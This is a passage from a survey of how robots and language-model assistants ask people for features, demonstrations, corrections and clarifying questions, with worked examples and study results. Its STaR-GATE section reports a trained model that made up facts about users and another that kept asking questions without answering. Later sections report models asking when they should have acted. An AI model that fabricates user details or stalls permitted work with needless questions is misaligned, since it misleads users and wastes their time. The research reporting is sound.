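A list of features helps only if people understand the features. Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz (2016), in *An HRI Approach to Feature Selection*, asked online workers which features would help a robot tell bowls, cups, pitchers and plates apart. The robot's features included colour values, the proportions of a box drawn around the object, and the number of visual landmarks found by an image-processing program. Classifiers trained on the features people chose did worse on average than classifiers that used every feature. In a second task, sorting groceries, people's choices did about as well as automatic feature selection. When asked what else would help, people suggested shape, weight, material and whether the object had a handle. They knew a lot about the objects that they couldn't express by choosing from the list.

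Even when the features are words, people may not know what one of them means. In Raghavan and colleagues' study, one person didn't mark "ct" as a sign of a story about earnings, and realised that it stood for "cents" only after reading the stories.

Neural networks make the problem worse because they learn their own features, which are unnamed patterns in thousands of internal numbers. Many don't correspond to anything a person would recognise, so the learner can't simply ask about them. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* that designers should therefore work explicitly on matching a robot's features to people's, as well as on teaching the task.

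*Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of mismatch. The robot may lack a feature that the person cares about, or it may have learned the feature badly, for instance from too few situations. A robot with no measure of how fragile an object is can't ask whether fragility matters. One with a poor measure may ask a sensible question, get a truthful "yes", and still handle a wine glass like a mug.

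When the person and the program do share a feature, a brief explanation can help the program label many examples. In Biswas and Parikh's *Simultaneous Active Learning of Classifiers & Attributes via Relative Feedback* (2013), a program guesses that a photograph shows a forest, and the person replies that the scene is too open to be one. If the program can already rank photographs by openness, it can rule out "forest" for every photograph more open than this one. But if its ranking doesn't match what the person means by open, the same reply produces many wrong labels.

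### Names from language models

One way to guarantee shared features is to build the reward model around names that people understand. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, used ten, including helpfulness, correctness and readability. Their model scores a chatbot's reply on each one and adds up the scores:

R = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₀c₁₀,

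where c is the reply's score on a concept and w is that concept's weight, which depends on the prompt. The learner uses information gain to choose both a pair of replies and a concept, then asks, for example, which reply is more readable.

This taught the model the concepts faster than random questions did, but made little difference to how well it predicted overall preferences. The benefit was a reward model that developers could inspect more easily. The answers came from GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would answer. A fixed list also excludes anything its designers didn't think of.

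Other researchers let the network learn its features first and name them afterwards. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses a second network to separate a reward model's internal activity into many features. GPT-4o then reads texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. GPT-4o linked one feature to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. A developer could ask people whether such a feature should raise the reward, but those people would be judging GPT-4o's description, which might not match what the feature responds to. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) addresses this risk with AI agents that test and refine their explanations of features.

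A language model can also decide which features matter. In *Masked IRL* (2025), it uses an instruction and a demonstration to identify the relevant parts of a robot's surroundings, and training then discourages the reward model from relying on the rest. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) uses a language model to infer why someone preferred a reply, for instance because it suited their background knowledge. Both methods save the teacher work, but the language model may misjudge what the person wants. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) leaves the judgement to the person. In its user study of a robot handling coffee, some participants read an explanation naming the feature it needed to learn about, such as a laptop, before they compared the robot's behaviours.

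Once features have names, there may be too many to ask about individually. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) describes a program that helps people find their favourite item in a database by asking about several attributes at a time. If the user says that none of the attributes shown matters, the program drops them all. Suppose only one of 64 attributes matters and each question covers eight. Eight questions identify its group, and three more find it by halving, for a total of 11 questions instead of up to 64.

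## Asking to be shown, and learning from corrections

A teacher who can't describe how a robot's hand should tilt around a glass can still move the hand into place. In a demonstration query, the learner picks a situation and asks the teacher to show the task from there. In a correction, the teacher steps in and changes what the robot is doing. A demonstration takes longer than a "yes" or "no", as the robot Simon's questions showed, but it shows the learner what to do as well as whether it went wrong.

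### Why a copied policy drifts

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is to record what the teacher did in each state and train a policy to predict the teacher's action. But once the policy is in control, its own actions determine which states come next. If a robot carrying a glass drifts slightly to the left, it may reach a state the teacher never visited, so it has no example of how to get back. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, which can take it even further from the demonstrations.

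*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how quickly these errors can build up. If a policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states the teacher visited, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over a task of T steps. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a task of 100 steps, that is an average of up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't compound.

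More demonstrations of the same kind may not help, because a skilled teacher rarely gets into trouble and so rarely shows how to get out of it. In one experiment, a program learned to play Super Mario Bros. by copying an expert planning algorithm. The expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. When the learner was right against one, it often stayed stuck, because no demonstration had started from that position.

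### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "Dataset Aggregation". It collects the teacher's answers in the states that the learner reaches by itself:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The learner runs its current policy and records the states it reaches.
3. The teacher gives the correct action for each of those states.
4. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole set, and returns to step 2.
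5. After the last round, the program keeps the policy that did best in a separate test.

One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A person supplied the correct steering for each image, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. Plain copying didn't improve with more laps, because the person's laps were very similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

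The method also has a guarantee. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

expected cost ≤ teacher's cost + uTε + a constant,

where ε is now the error rate in the states the learners visited. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and mistakes grow only in proportion to T. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for copying.

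DAgger requires a lot of work from the teacher, who has to supply about 15,000 steering values over fifteen laps while the learner drives. The learner also has to actually make its mistakes, which matters more when it is handling a glass than when it is driving a simulated kart. Letting the teacher control some of the early actions can reduce both problems. In the Mario game, this also slightly improved the final policy, probably because the learner spent less time stuck in one place, collecting almost identical examples.

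### Asking only where help is needed

A learner can save the teacher's time by requesting demonstrations only in some states. *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011) describes two early versions of this approach. Chernova and Veloso's agent requested a demonstration in states where it was uncertain what to do, and Gribovskaya and colleagues' robot requested one from points outside the region where its learned motion was stable.

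Cakmak and Thomaz illustrate a further test with a robot that has seen five demonstrations of pouring water into a cup. The robot picks a new starting position and asks whether pouring can start there. If the teacher says "yes", the robot predicts where its current policy would take the bottle. If the motion would end in a suitable position, the robot can perform it and ask, "Can I pour like this?" Otherwise, it asks, "Can you show pouring from here?" It can also perform the part it knows and ask the teacher to finish.

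This test checks where the motion would end, which is useful because a policy can be confident and wrong. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) extends the idea with a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors a real robot and its surroundings. An operator gives demonstrations in virtual reality only when the twin detects a failure, and doesn't have to supervise the training that follows.

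The operator could also stop before reaching the goal. These partial demonstrations took fewer attempts and less time than complete ones, which had an effort rating of 90. But a shorter demonstration saves effort only if the learner can make good use of it. With partial demonstrations, two versions of a new training method succeeded in 100% and 83% of tests, averaged over six training runs, while two simpler methods succeeded in only 17% and 0%.

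### Asking for an action to learn the reward

DAgger learns what the teacher would do, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to find a reward function that would explain the teacher's actions. A robot that has this reward function can plan for situations in which the teacher would have acted differently. *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) introduced a version in which the learner picks the states where it asks the teacher what to do.

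Their learner assumes that the teacher chooses action a in state s with probability

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and β is the rationality coefficient. The method then runs as a loop:

1. The learner draws a sample of reward functions that fit the demonstrations so far.
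2. For each one, it works out the best policy.
3. In every state, it measures how much these policies disagree about the probability of each action.
4. It asks the teacher what to do in the state with the most disagreement, adds the answer and repeats.

Like information gain, this rule skips states where every reward function makes the actions equally good, because the teacher's choice there would reveal nothing about the reward.

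In a small example, an agent had to find the highest point of a curve by moving left or right among 21 positions between −1 and 1. The peak was at 0.15, and the first demonstrations covered only the two ends. The agent then asked what to do at 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, closing in on the peak much as the earlier threshold search did on a boundary.

Lopes and colleagues then used a grid of 225 squares in which only the position of the goal was unknown. Over 50 trials, their method reached the same error as random questioning with about a third as many answers. It had no clear advantage on a grid of 100 squares that could each have a different, unrelated reward, because an answer about one square then reveals little about the others and no square is an especially good one to ask about. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) later gave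 an algorithm with a theoretical limit on how many samples it needs.

### Asking the teacher to attend to something

A new starting point doesn't help if the teacher keeps overlooking the same thing. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person showing a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so its distance from the laptop varies between demonstrations. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too focused on the cup to show that they do.

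The researchers express this by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)).

Here φᵢ(τ) is the value of feature i over trajectory τ, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently the demonstrations reflect that. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the probability. If the product is zero, the person may be indifferent to the feature (θᵢ = 0) or may have failed to attend to it (βᵢ = 0). More demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish between the two.

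The robot therefore looks for features that vary widely. It compares each feature's variance with that feature's variance in simulations where a policy either pursued or ignored it, since 10 centimetres might be a lot for one feature and little for another. A language model helps exclude features that are probably irrelevant. The robot then says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for demonstrations with that feature in mind. When learning, it gives each set of demonstrations more weight as evidence about the features the person was attending to.

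In a simulation and a user study with a real robot arm, these requests recovered the reward significantly better than random queries or passively collected demonstrations. People also gave more informative demonstrations after hearing the explanation than after only watching the robot. Like other methods that start from a fixed list of features, this one can't generate requests about features missing from the list.

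*ACE-CaP-0* (2026) lets a coding agent, an AI system that writes the robot's control program, decide when to ask for a demonstration. The agent can ask a person to guide the robot's arms through a task when it judges that this would help, for example to learn how to coordinate both arms. It then uses video, the arms' paths and key joint positions from the demonstration to write or revise the code.

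### The teacher's time and skill

Even well-chosen demonstrations can take many hours to collect. *Hand2Robot* (2026) tests whether videos of people using their own hands can replace some of the robot demonstrations. The three tasks are placing a vase, opening a box and inserting toast.

| Robot demonstrations per task | Hand demonstrations per task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 48.3% |
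| 40 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 60 | 0 | 81.7% |
| 20 | 100 | 80.0% |
| 0 | 100 | 8.3% |

One hundred demonstrations that people gave with their own hands replaced about 40 given on the robot, but were almost useless without any robot demonstrations. Whether this saves time depends on how much faster people can demonstrate a task by hand than on the robot.

Teaching a robot by demonstration also takes skill. A person can complete a task and still teach it poorly, for instance by relying on touch when the robot has only cameras. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) describes a course that trains novices to meet targets chosen by how well a robot performed after learning from people's demonstrations. Robots taught by trained novices succeeded more often than those taught by untrained ones, and the trained novices kept the skill for two months.

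Practice won't help people demonstrate tasks they can judge but not perform, such as the simulated robot's backflip. Corrections require less of the teacher, because the robot does most of the task and the teacher changes only what is wrong.

### How a push becomes evidence

Robots that work near people usually give way when someone pushes them, then return to their planned path. So if a robot is carrying a mug too high, its owner has to keep pushing it down. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) argues that the robot should treat the push as information about what the person wants.

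Their robot assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. When someone pushes it, it does the following:

1. It bends its planned trajectory in the direction of the push, smoothly and with the two ends fixed, to estimate the trajectory the person intended.
2. It adds up each feature along both trajectories.
3. It moves the weights towards the features of the corrected trajectory.
4. It plans the rest of the task with the new weights.

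The update in step 3 is

new θ = old θ + α[Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)],

where θ is the list of weights, Φ is the list of feature totals and α sets the size of the step. The rule follows from assuming that people tend to choose corrections that earn more reward for little effort. The effort doesn't depend on the weights, so it drops out of the calculation.

Suppose a robot is carrying a glass and has two features, closeness to the table and uprightness. Their weights are 0 and 0.5. The planned trajectory scores 2 for closeness and 9 for uprightness. The owner pushes the arm down, and the corrected trajectory scores 6 and 7. With α = 0.1, the new weights are

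closeness: 0 + 0.1 × (6 − 2) = 0.4,

uprightness: 0.5 + 0.1 × (7 − 9) = 0.3.

Under the old weights, the planned trajectory scored 4.5 and the corrected one 3.5. The new weights reverse these scores, so the robot now keeps the glass low for the rest of the journey, including places where nobody has pushed it.

Ten people tested the method on a robot arm carrying a cup. They had to keep the cup upright, bring it closer to the table or move it away from a laptop. Compared with a robot that didn't learn from pushes, the learning robot needed significantly less force and contact time, and performed the tasks better. On a seven-point scale, people rated its understanding at 5.1 and the other robot's at 1.7. They didn't find it more predictable, and one person said it seemed to "fall into another mode" after a hard push.

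All ten participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which behaviour to teach. Each task had only one weight to correct, so the robot couldn't attribute a correction to the wrong feature.

### One feature at a time

A push can teach the robot the wrong thing. In the glass example, the owner wanted the glass lower but tilted it by accident, and the robot learned that keeping it upright mattered less. The owner may now have to make a second correction to undo this.

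Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) tested a simple remedy in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. The robot assumes that each push is meant to change one feature, and updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. The features need comparable scales for the robot to compare their changes fairly. In the example, closeness changed by 4 and uprightness by 2, so the robot updates the closeness weight to 0.4 and leaves the uprightness weight at 0.5. The owner can still change uprightness with a later push.

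In a simulation, an imprecise teacher who tended to pull the robot towards their own body had to correct it during an average of 5.24 time steps when the robot updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated only one. The two rules did equally well with a perfectly accurate teacher.

The results with 12 real people were less clear. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, the robot learned the reward better by updating one feature at a time. When only the height was wrong, this rule protected the angle better, but the robot learned the height less well. One possible reason is that a clumsy push sometimes changed the angle more than the height, so the robot discarded the part the person intended. In both tasks, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction under this rule, and people felt they had less to undo. But they didn't use significantly less time or force to make corrections.

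The owner may also be correcting something that isn't among the robot's features. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) developed a way for a robot to learn even when its set of possible objectives may not include the person's. The method reduced unintended learning in a study with a robot arm.

### Editing the scene

Some preferences are hard to express by moving the robot. If a cup stands beside a laptop and the teacher pulls the arm away from both, the robot can't tell which object mattered. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, October 2026) proposes letting the teacher move the objects instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the teacher edits a virtual scene until the motion is acceptable. Since the motion hasn't changed, it must have become acceptable because of the object that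 moved.

Their system, FERRET, learns from traces, sequences that run from a bad situation to a good one. A trace might show the arm moving away from the laptop, or the laptop moving away from the arm. A neural network learns a feature whose value falls along each trace. The researchers compared a version that receives the position of each object relative to the robot's hand with "graph" versions that work out the relations between objects on their own. They tested three situations, with five training runs for each number of traces.

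| Preference | What happened |
|---|---|
| Avoid a laptop | The version with relative positions learned this consistently from both kinds of trace. From scene edits, the graph versions avoided too wide an area. |
| Avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it | No version could separate the objects from robot movements. With scene edits, the version with relative positions came close to the right answer. |
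| Avoid a laptop only when carrying an open cup | This test used robot movements, some with a closed cup. The graph versions were best at learning that the closed cup didn't matter. |

The researchers made all the traces themselves and haven't yet tested the method on other people. An edit can have more than one explanation. Moving the laptop away from the arm's path may also move it away from the cup, so the robot could wrongly infer that the owner wants the two kept apart. If the owner has a preference about the motion itself, such as its speed, they still have to correct the robot.

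### "More to the left"

A teacher can also say which way an action should change without showing the right action. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, call this relative feedback. Their program trains a neural network to predict the teacher's answer, then uses it to adjust the agent's proposed action:

adjusted action = action + predicted change.

It repeats this until the action hardly changes or it reaches a set limit. Each adjustment can lead to actions the teacher never judged, the same drift that affects copied policies. The researchers therefore use DAgger to collect new answers about the adjusted actions.

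During training, the network guides every second attempt, so that the agent finds rewards sooner but also explores by itself. The researchers tested this on a simulated billiards game and on a four-legged robot that had to reach a goal without collisions. In these comparisons, programs served as the teacher, and each method had five training runs.

In billiards, 500 to 1,000 answers giving relative feedback cut the training time by about a third. Ratings of right or wrong needed five times as many labels for the same improvement. Demonstrations did about as well as relative feedback or slightly worse. In navigation, relative feedback worked with 350 to 500 answers, and ratings needed almost ten times as many. But 50 to 100 demonstrations were enough there. Simply heading for the goal was a good strategy, and a few demonstrations could convey it.

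Directional corrections outperform ratings partly because they carry more information. In billiards, a shot passed if its direction was within 5° of the correct one. A random shot would pass about 3% of the time, so a rating would carry only about 0.18 bits, whereas "left" or "right" carries about 1 bit. In navigation, the margin was 20°, so a rating would carry about 0.5 bits. That difference would predict a twofold advantage for corrections, but the researchers found a tenfold one. Unlike a rating of "wrong", a direction also shows the agent what to try next.

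The same method can adjust a policy after training. When the researchers rotated the navigation robot's distance sensor by 15°, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 answers raised it to 82%. About 500 answers also taught it to pass obstacles on a preferred side 96% of the time, up from 48%, without reducing its success rate. But in a very different building, where it needed larger changes, feedback reduced its success rate from 68% to between 61% and 65%.

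In a final test, the researchers answered the questions themselves, choosing between "already optimal", "clockwise" and "counterclockwise". They gave 500 answers in less than 40 minutes, or about one every five seconds, and the resulting policy steered a real robot through obstacle courses with few collisions. The teacher needs to know which way the robot should turn, but doesn't need to be able to steer it. The right direction is easy to judge when a robot is walking around a box. Few people could say which joint should move further in a backflip, though people could still pick the better of two attempts.

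## Clarifying questions asked by language models

Before acting, an agent can ask a clarifying question in ordinary language about something the user's request left unspecified. A correction comes only after the agent has done something wrong, which is too late if it has already paid for a flight. Language models can ask about almost anything without a fixed list of features, but they still have to decide which questions are worth the user's time.

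### One trip, two unknowns

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight to Lisbon on the first Friday in May. The assistant could proceed like this:

1. It lists the details that the request leaves open and that could affect the booking.
2. It estimates how likely each possible preference is, using the request, earlier conversations and what people usually want.
3. It drafts some questions and predicts the possible answers.
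4. For each answer, it works out what it would book and how much better that would suit the user than its best guess now.
5. If the best question is worth more than the effort of answering it, the assistant asks, updates its estimates and returns to step 3. Otherwise, it books the flight.

Suppose an assistant is booking a flight for a user who might want either a nonstop flight or the cheapest one, and either a window or an aisle seat. The assistant estimates a 60% chance that the user wants a nonstop flight and has no information about the seat preference. The wrong flight would be worth $50 less to the user than the right one, and the wrong seat $4 less. The user would pay $3 to avoid answering a question.

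| Open detail | Chance that the best guess is wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected loss from guessing | Value of asking, minus $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonstop or cheapest | 40% | $50 | $20 | $17 |
| Window or aisle | 50% | $4 | $2 | −$1 |

The assistant should ask about the flight and guess the seat. Information gain is higher for the seat question, at 1 bit compared with 0.97, but it doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. The last column is the expected value of information, described earlier, minus the penalty for asking.

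If past bookings made the assistant 95% sure about the flight, guessing would have an expected loss of only $2.50, so it shouldn't ask about that either. Guessing might also be better if the user will check a draft itinerary before anyone pays. If correcting the draft takes $5 worth of effort, a guess with a 40% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $2, which is less than the $3 cost of asking.

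### GATE and STaR-GATE

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) introduced an early version of this approach, called generative active task elicitation (GATE). Li, Tamkin and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to question people for five minutes and then predict their judgements of new cases. GPT-4 either invented examples for people to judge, asked yes-or-no questions or asked open-ended ones. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled existing examples. Each of the 388 participants dealt with one subject: which articles they would read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

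Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs on all three subjects, but the study had too few participants to establish this for the loaf-of-bread subject. People generally found answering GPT-4's questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and sometimes less demanding.

GPT-4 had only a prompt to tell it what to ask. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, trained a small model to ask better questions. Their method uses three language models. The Questioner is the model in training, the Roleplayer answers as a user with an invented life story, and the Oracle reads that life story and writes an ideal reply to the user's request. Training repeats this loop:

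1. For each request, the Questioner has ten conversations with the Roleplayer, with up to three questions in each.
2. The program keeps the conversation that makes the Oracle's reply most probable according to the original, untrained Questioner.
3. It trains the Questioner on the questions in that conversation and on the reply that the Questioner itself gave afterwards.

After two rounds, GPT-4 chose the trained model's replies over the original model's on 72% of tasks. The replies in step 3 were essential. When the model was trained only on questions, it stopped answering and kept asking questions. When it was trained on the Oracle's replies instead of its own, it learned to make up facts about users, because the Oracle's replies contained details that had never come up in the conversation.

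Andukuri and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF makes models ask fewer follow-up questions. One likely reason is that this training usually rewards a single reply to a single message, so it doesn't reward a question for improving the model's next reply.

### Weighing the answer against the effort

GATE and STaR-GATE look for useful questions but don't calculate whether each one is worth the user's effort to answer. Two methods from 2026 calculate this during the conversation, without extra training.

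In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model estimate the probability of each thing the user might want, then re-estimate these probabilities for every possible answer to a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question. They compared this with several simpler rules, including one that keeps asking until the model's confidence passes a fixed threshold, which doesn't account for the stakes. In one of their tests, a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal, so the same amount of doubt justified more questions about the diagnosis. Across four tasks and a range of penalties for asking questions, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

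Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, allow free-form questions and consider acting first and waiting for a correction. When a factual question is ambiguous, the model writes five possible meanings and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then drafts five questions, simulates the user's answers and scores the replies it would then give. It asks only if the best question is worth more than replying immediately, after allowing for the length of the messages.

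With GPT-5.4-mini, two rules that aimed only to reduce uncertainty produced replies about as accurate as those from the researchers' method, but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The researchers also tested their method on simulated cooking tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The method satisfied 56% of new users' preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

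When simulated users could correct a reply, this was the only method tested that reduced the total number of questions and corrections. The other methods led to more questions, even though mistakes had become easier to fix. More reasoning didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above "low", and the researchers suggest that the extra reasoning went into composing an answer.

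### Whose preferences get guessed

An assistant that asks only when the average benefit is large enough can serve some people badly. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, show this with a simple model. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups. Members of one group start with "no" to everything and members of the other with "yes" to everything, then each preference flips with probability p. The assistant knows these probabilities and the size of each group, but not which group a user belongs to. It asks about k preferences and guesses the rest. The user's utility is

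U = n − k − B,

where B is the number of wrong guesses. Answering a question therefore costs the user as much as one wrong guess. With ten preferences and p = 0.1, the average utility works out as follows:

| Questions | Groups of equal size | 90% of users in one group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

With equal groups, one question is best because the answer usually reveals the user's group, which helps with the other nine guesses. If preferences are much noisier, the answer reveals too little, and at p = 0.4 asking one question lowers the average from 5.0 to 4.7.

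When 90% of users belong to one group, the assistant achieves the highest average utility by asking nothing and assuming that everyone belongs to the majority. Average utility is then 9 for users in the majority and 1 for users in the minority. Park and colleagues conclude that maximising average utility can systematically under-serve people with unusual preferences, even when those preferences would be easy to discover.

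The researchers also consider a planner who gives extra weight to users with low utility. A little extra weight can justify more questions, but in this model, increasing it far enough brings the best number of questions back to zero, because each question also burdens the users who are worst off. The result depends on how much effort a question takes. In a test with 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, each question counted as 0.3 of a wrong guess. Asking about four kinds gave the best average, but asking about all ten was best under the strongest concern for inequality that they plotted.

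### Learning a person's values from a short survey

An assistant could ask fewer questions about each request if it already knew something about the user. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) infers a person's values from a few survey answers. A neural network converts the answers into a probability distribution over 32 numbers, with an estimate and an uncertainty for each. A second network uses the estimates to adjust a language model's internal activity so the model's choices become more like that person's.

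The system chooses each survey question by how much its answer should reveal about the person's answers to a set of target questions:

score(q) = average over targets t of I(answer to q; answer to t).

Here I is mutual information, the expected number of bits that one answer reveals about another. After each answer, the system updates its distribution and rescores the remaining questions. It stops when the best score falls below a set fraction of the first question's score. For example, if the first question scored 0.2 bits and the fraction were one tenth, it would stop once every remaining question scored below 0.02 bits.

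Xu and colleagues tested this with recorded answers from 848 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and immigration. They measured how much of the benefit of having all of a person's answers the system could get from only a few. It got 43.5% of the benefit from one question and 70.1% from two. It stopped after an average of 8.1 of the 131 questions, by which point it had 93.5%. A standard adaptive test, which places each person on a single scale, got at most about 42%.

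These are shares of a modest improvement. In a related test, a person's own answers predicted their other answers only 8.7 percentage points better than someone else's answers did. The system also did worse on a second survey, about medicine, science and general beliefs about the world. It got 62.5% of the benefit with about a quarter of the questions, which was not significantly better than the standard test.

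Xu and colleagues warn that survey answers are only modestly related to behaviour. Someone who says they care about the environment may still want the cheapest flight. When people held the majority view on the second survey, adjusting the model to their inferred values lowered its prediction accuracy by 3.7 percentage points.

### When there is no decision to improve

A journalist or oral historian often asks questions without a particular decision in mind, so there may be no gain in utility to calculate. Information gain isn't enough either, because equally informative answers can differ in importance. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a recruiter, who would care much more about whether a job candidate would relocate than whether they prefer coffee to tea, though each answer can carry one bit. The paper studies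 what language models treat as worth pursuing.

One study gave 11 open-weight models the same arguments about controversial subjects and measured the probability that each would say "yes" when asked whether an argument was worth pursuing for a given objective. The models often disagreed, with most correlations between pairs falling between 0.2 and 0.6.

They then simulated 100-step interviews. At each step, a model scored seven opinions that the respondent might hold, four on the current topic and three on others, and the program pursued the highest-scoring one. The interviews covered an average of 23 of the 71 topics with Phi-4-mini and 45 with Qwen2.5-14B. The material and selection rule were the same, so a developer's choice of model can determine whether an interview covers many topics or explores fewer in depth.

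Showing a model the history of what it had already learned didn't reliably stop it from returning to the same points. With the history, Qwen2.5-14B gave an average score of 0.89 to opinions that closely resembled ones the respondent had already confirmed, compared with 0.90 without it. Adding an instruction that repeated information was less valuable lowered the score with the history to 0.26, but the instruction had little effect on some smaller models.

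The simulation left out most of what happens in a conversation. The models didn't write any questions, and a virtual coin toss determined whether the respondent held each opinion. A real person's answers would be more consistent and might lead to topics that weren't on the list.

### Recognising when no question is needed

If there is only one flight to Lisbon that Friday, the assistant has no reason to ask whether the user prefers a nonstop flight or a cheap one. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested whether models recognise situations like this. Their problems involve allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching people according to their preferences. The model has to pick the right response:

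- **Act** if one option is acceptable whatever the missing preference or goal turns out to be.
- **Ask** if each possibility has an acceptable option but no option works for all of them.
- **Relax** a constraint if no option meets them all, by proposing the smallest permitted change.

The two problems in each pair share the same kind of uncertainty or constraint, but the model should act in one and ask a question or relax the constraint in the other. A model that asks whenever information is missing will therefore fail half of those problems. GPT-6-Astra chose the right response 93% of the time and Claude-5-Sonnet 87%. Most of their mistakes were on problems where they should have acted.

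| Right response | Problems | GPT-6-Astra's errors | Claude-5-Sonnet's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 2,160 | 303 | 468 |
| Ask or relax | 2,160 | 18 | 83 |

The prompt was partly responsible. When the researchers specified exactly what an answer had to contain and asked for supporting evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference, on half of these problems, GPT-6-Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 97.6% and Claude-5-Sonnet's from 85.7% to 94.2%. An assistant would also discover that a question is unnecessary by working out the best option for each possible answer.

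Unlike most conversations, the problems list all the options, have exact solutions and don't penalize asking a question. They also leave out cases like the airline seat, where the answer would change the booking but the question still isn't worth asking.

### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the largest published count of clarifying questions. It covers 500,000 sessions with the company's programming agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software company Cosmic, the agent asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

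Of the agent's stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify something vague or incomplete. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons, and cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. So although the count shows that the agent asks more when tasks are harder, it doesn't show whether the questions help.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) compared models on simulated office work in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. GPT-5.2 tended to ask about specifics, such as whether "Q1" meant the financial or the calendar year, while Claude asked broader questions, for example about the output format. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the task and Claude 50%. By then, an answer could mean redoing some of the work.

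Models trained to ask clarifying questions can still stop too soon. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), trained assistants asked about missing details before generating an image. When they could decide when to stop, they asked at least one question in most conversations but didn't use all the questions they were allowed. GPT-6-Astra asked too many questions in the logic puzzles, so a general instruction to ask more would help some systems and make others worse.

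### When the answer is unreliable

Most of these tests use language models to play the users. Real people can get bored, whereas a simulated user does not, and it can draw on a written description of the preferences it is meant to have. The questioner may also adapt to one simulator's habits. STaR-GATE's 72% success rate fell to 65% with a different Roleplayer and peaked at 62% with another. Li, Tamkin and colleagues found that GPT-4 could stand in for people in tests about articles and email addresses, but not about the ethics of stealing bread. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people check their simulator, the people agreed with it on whether to accept a reply in 72 of 89 cases. The researchers still describe tests with real users as an important next step.

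Real users may not have formed the preference the assistant asks about. One participant in the GATE study wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Someone planning a first visit to Lisbon may not know whether they would enjoy its museums more than its cafés.

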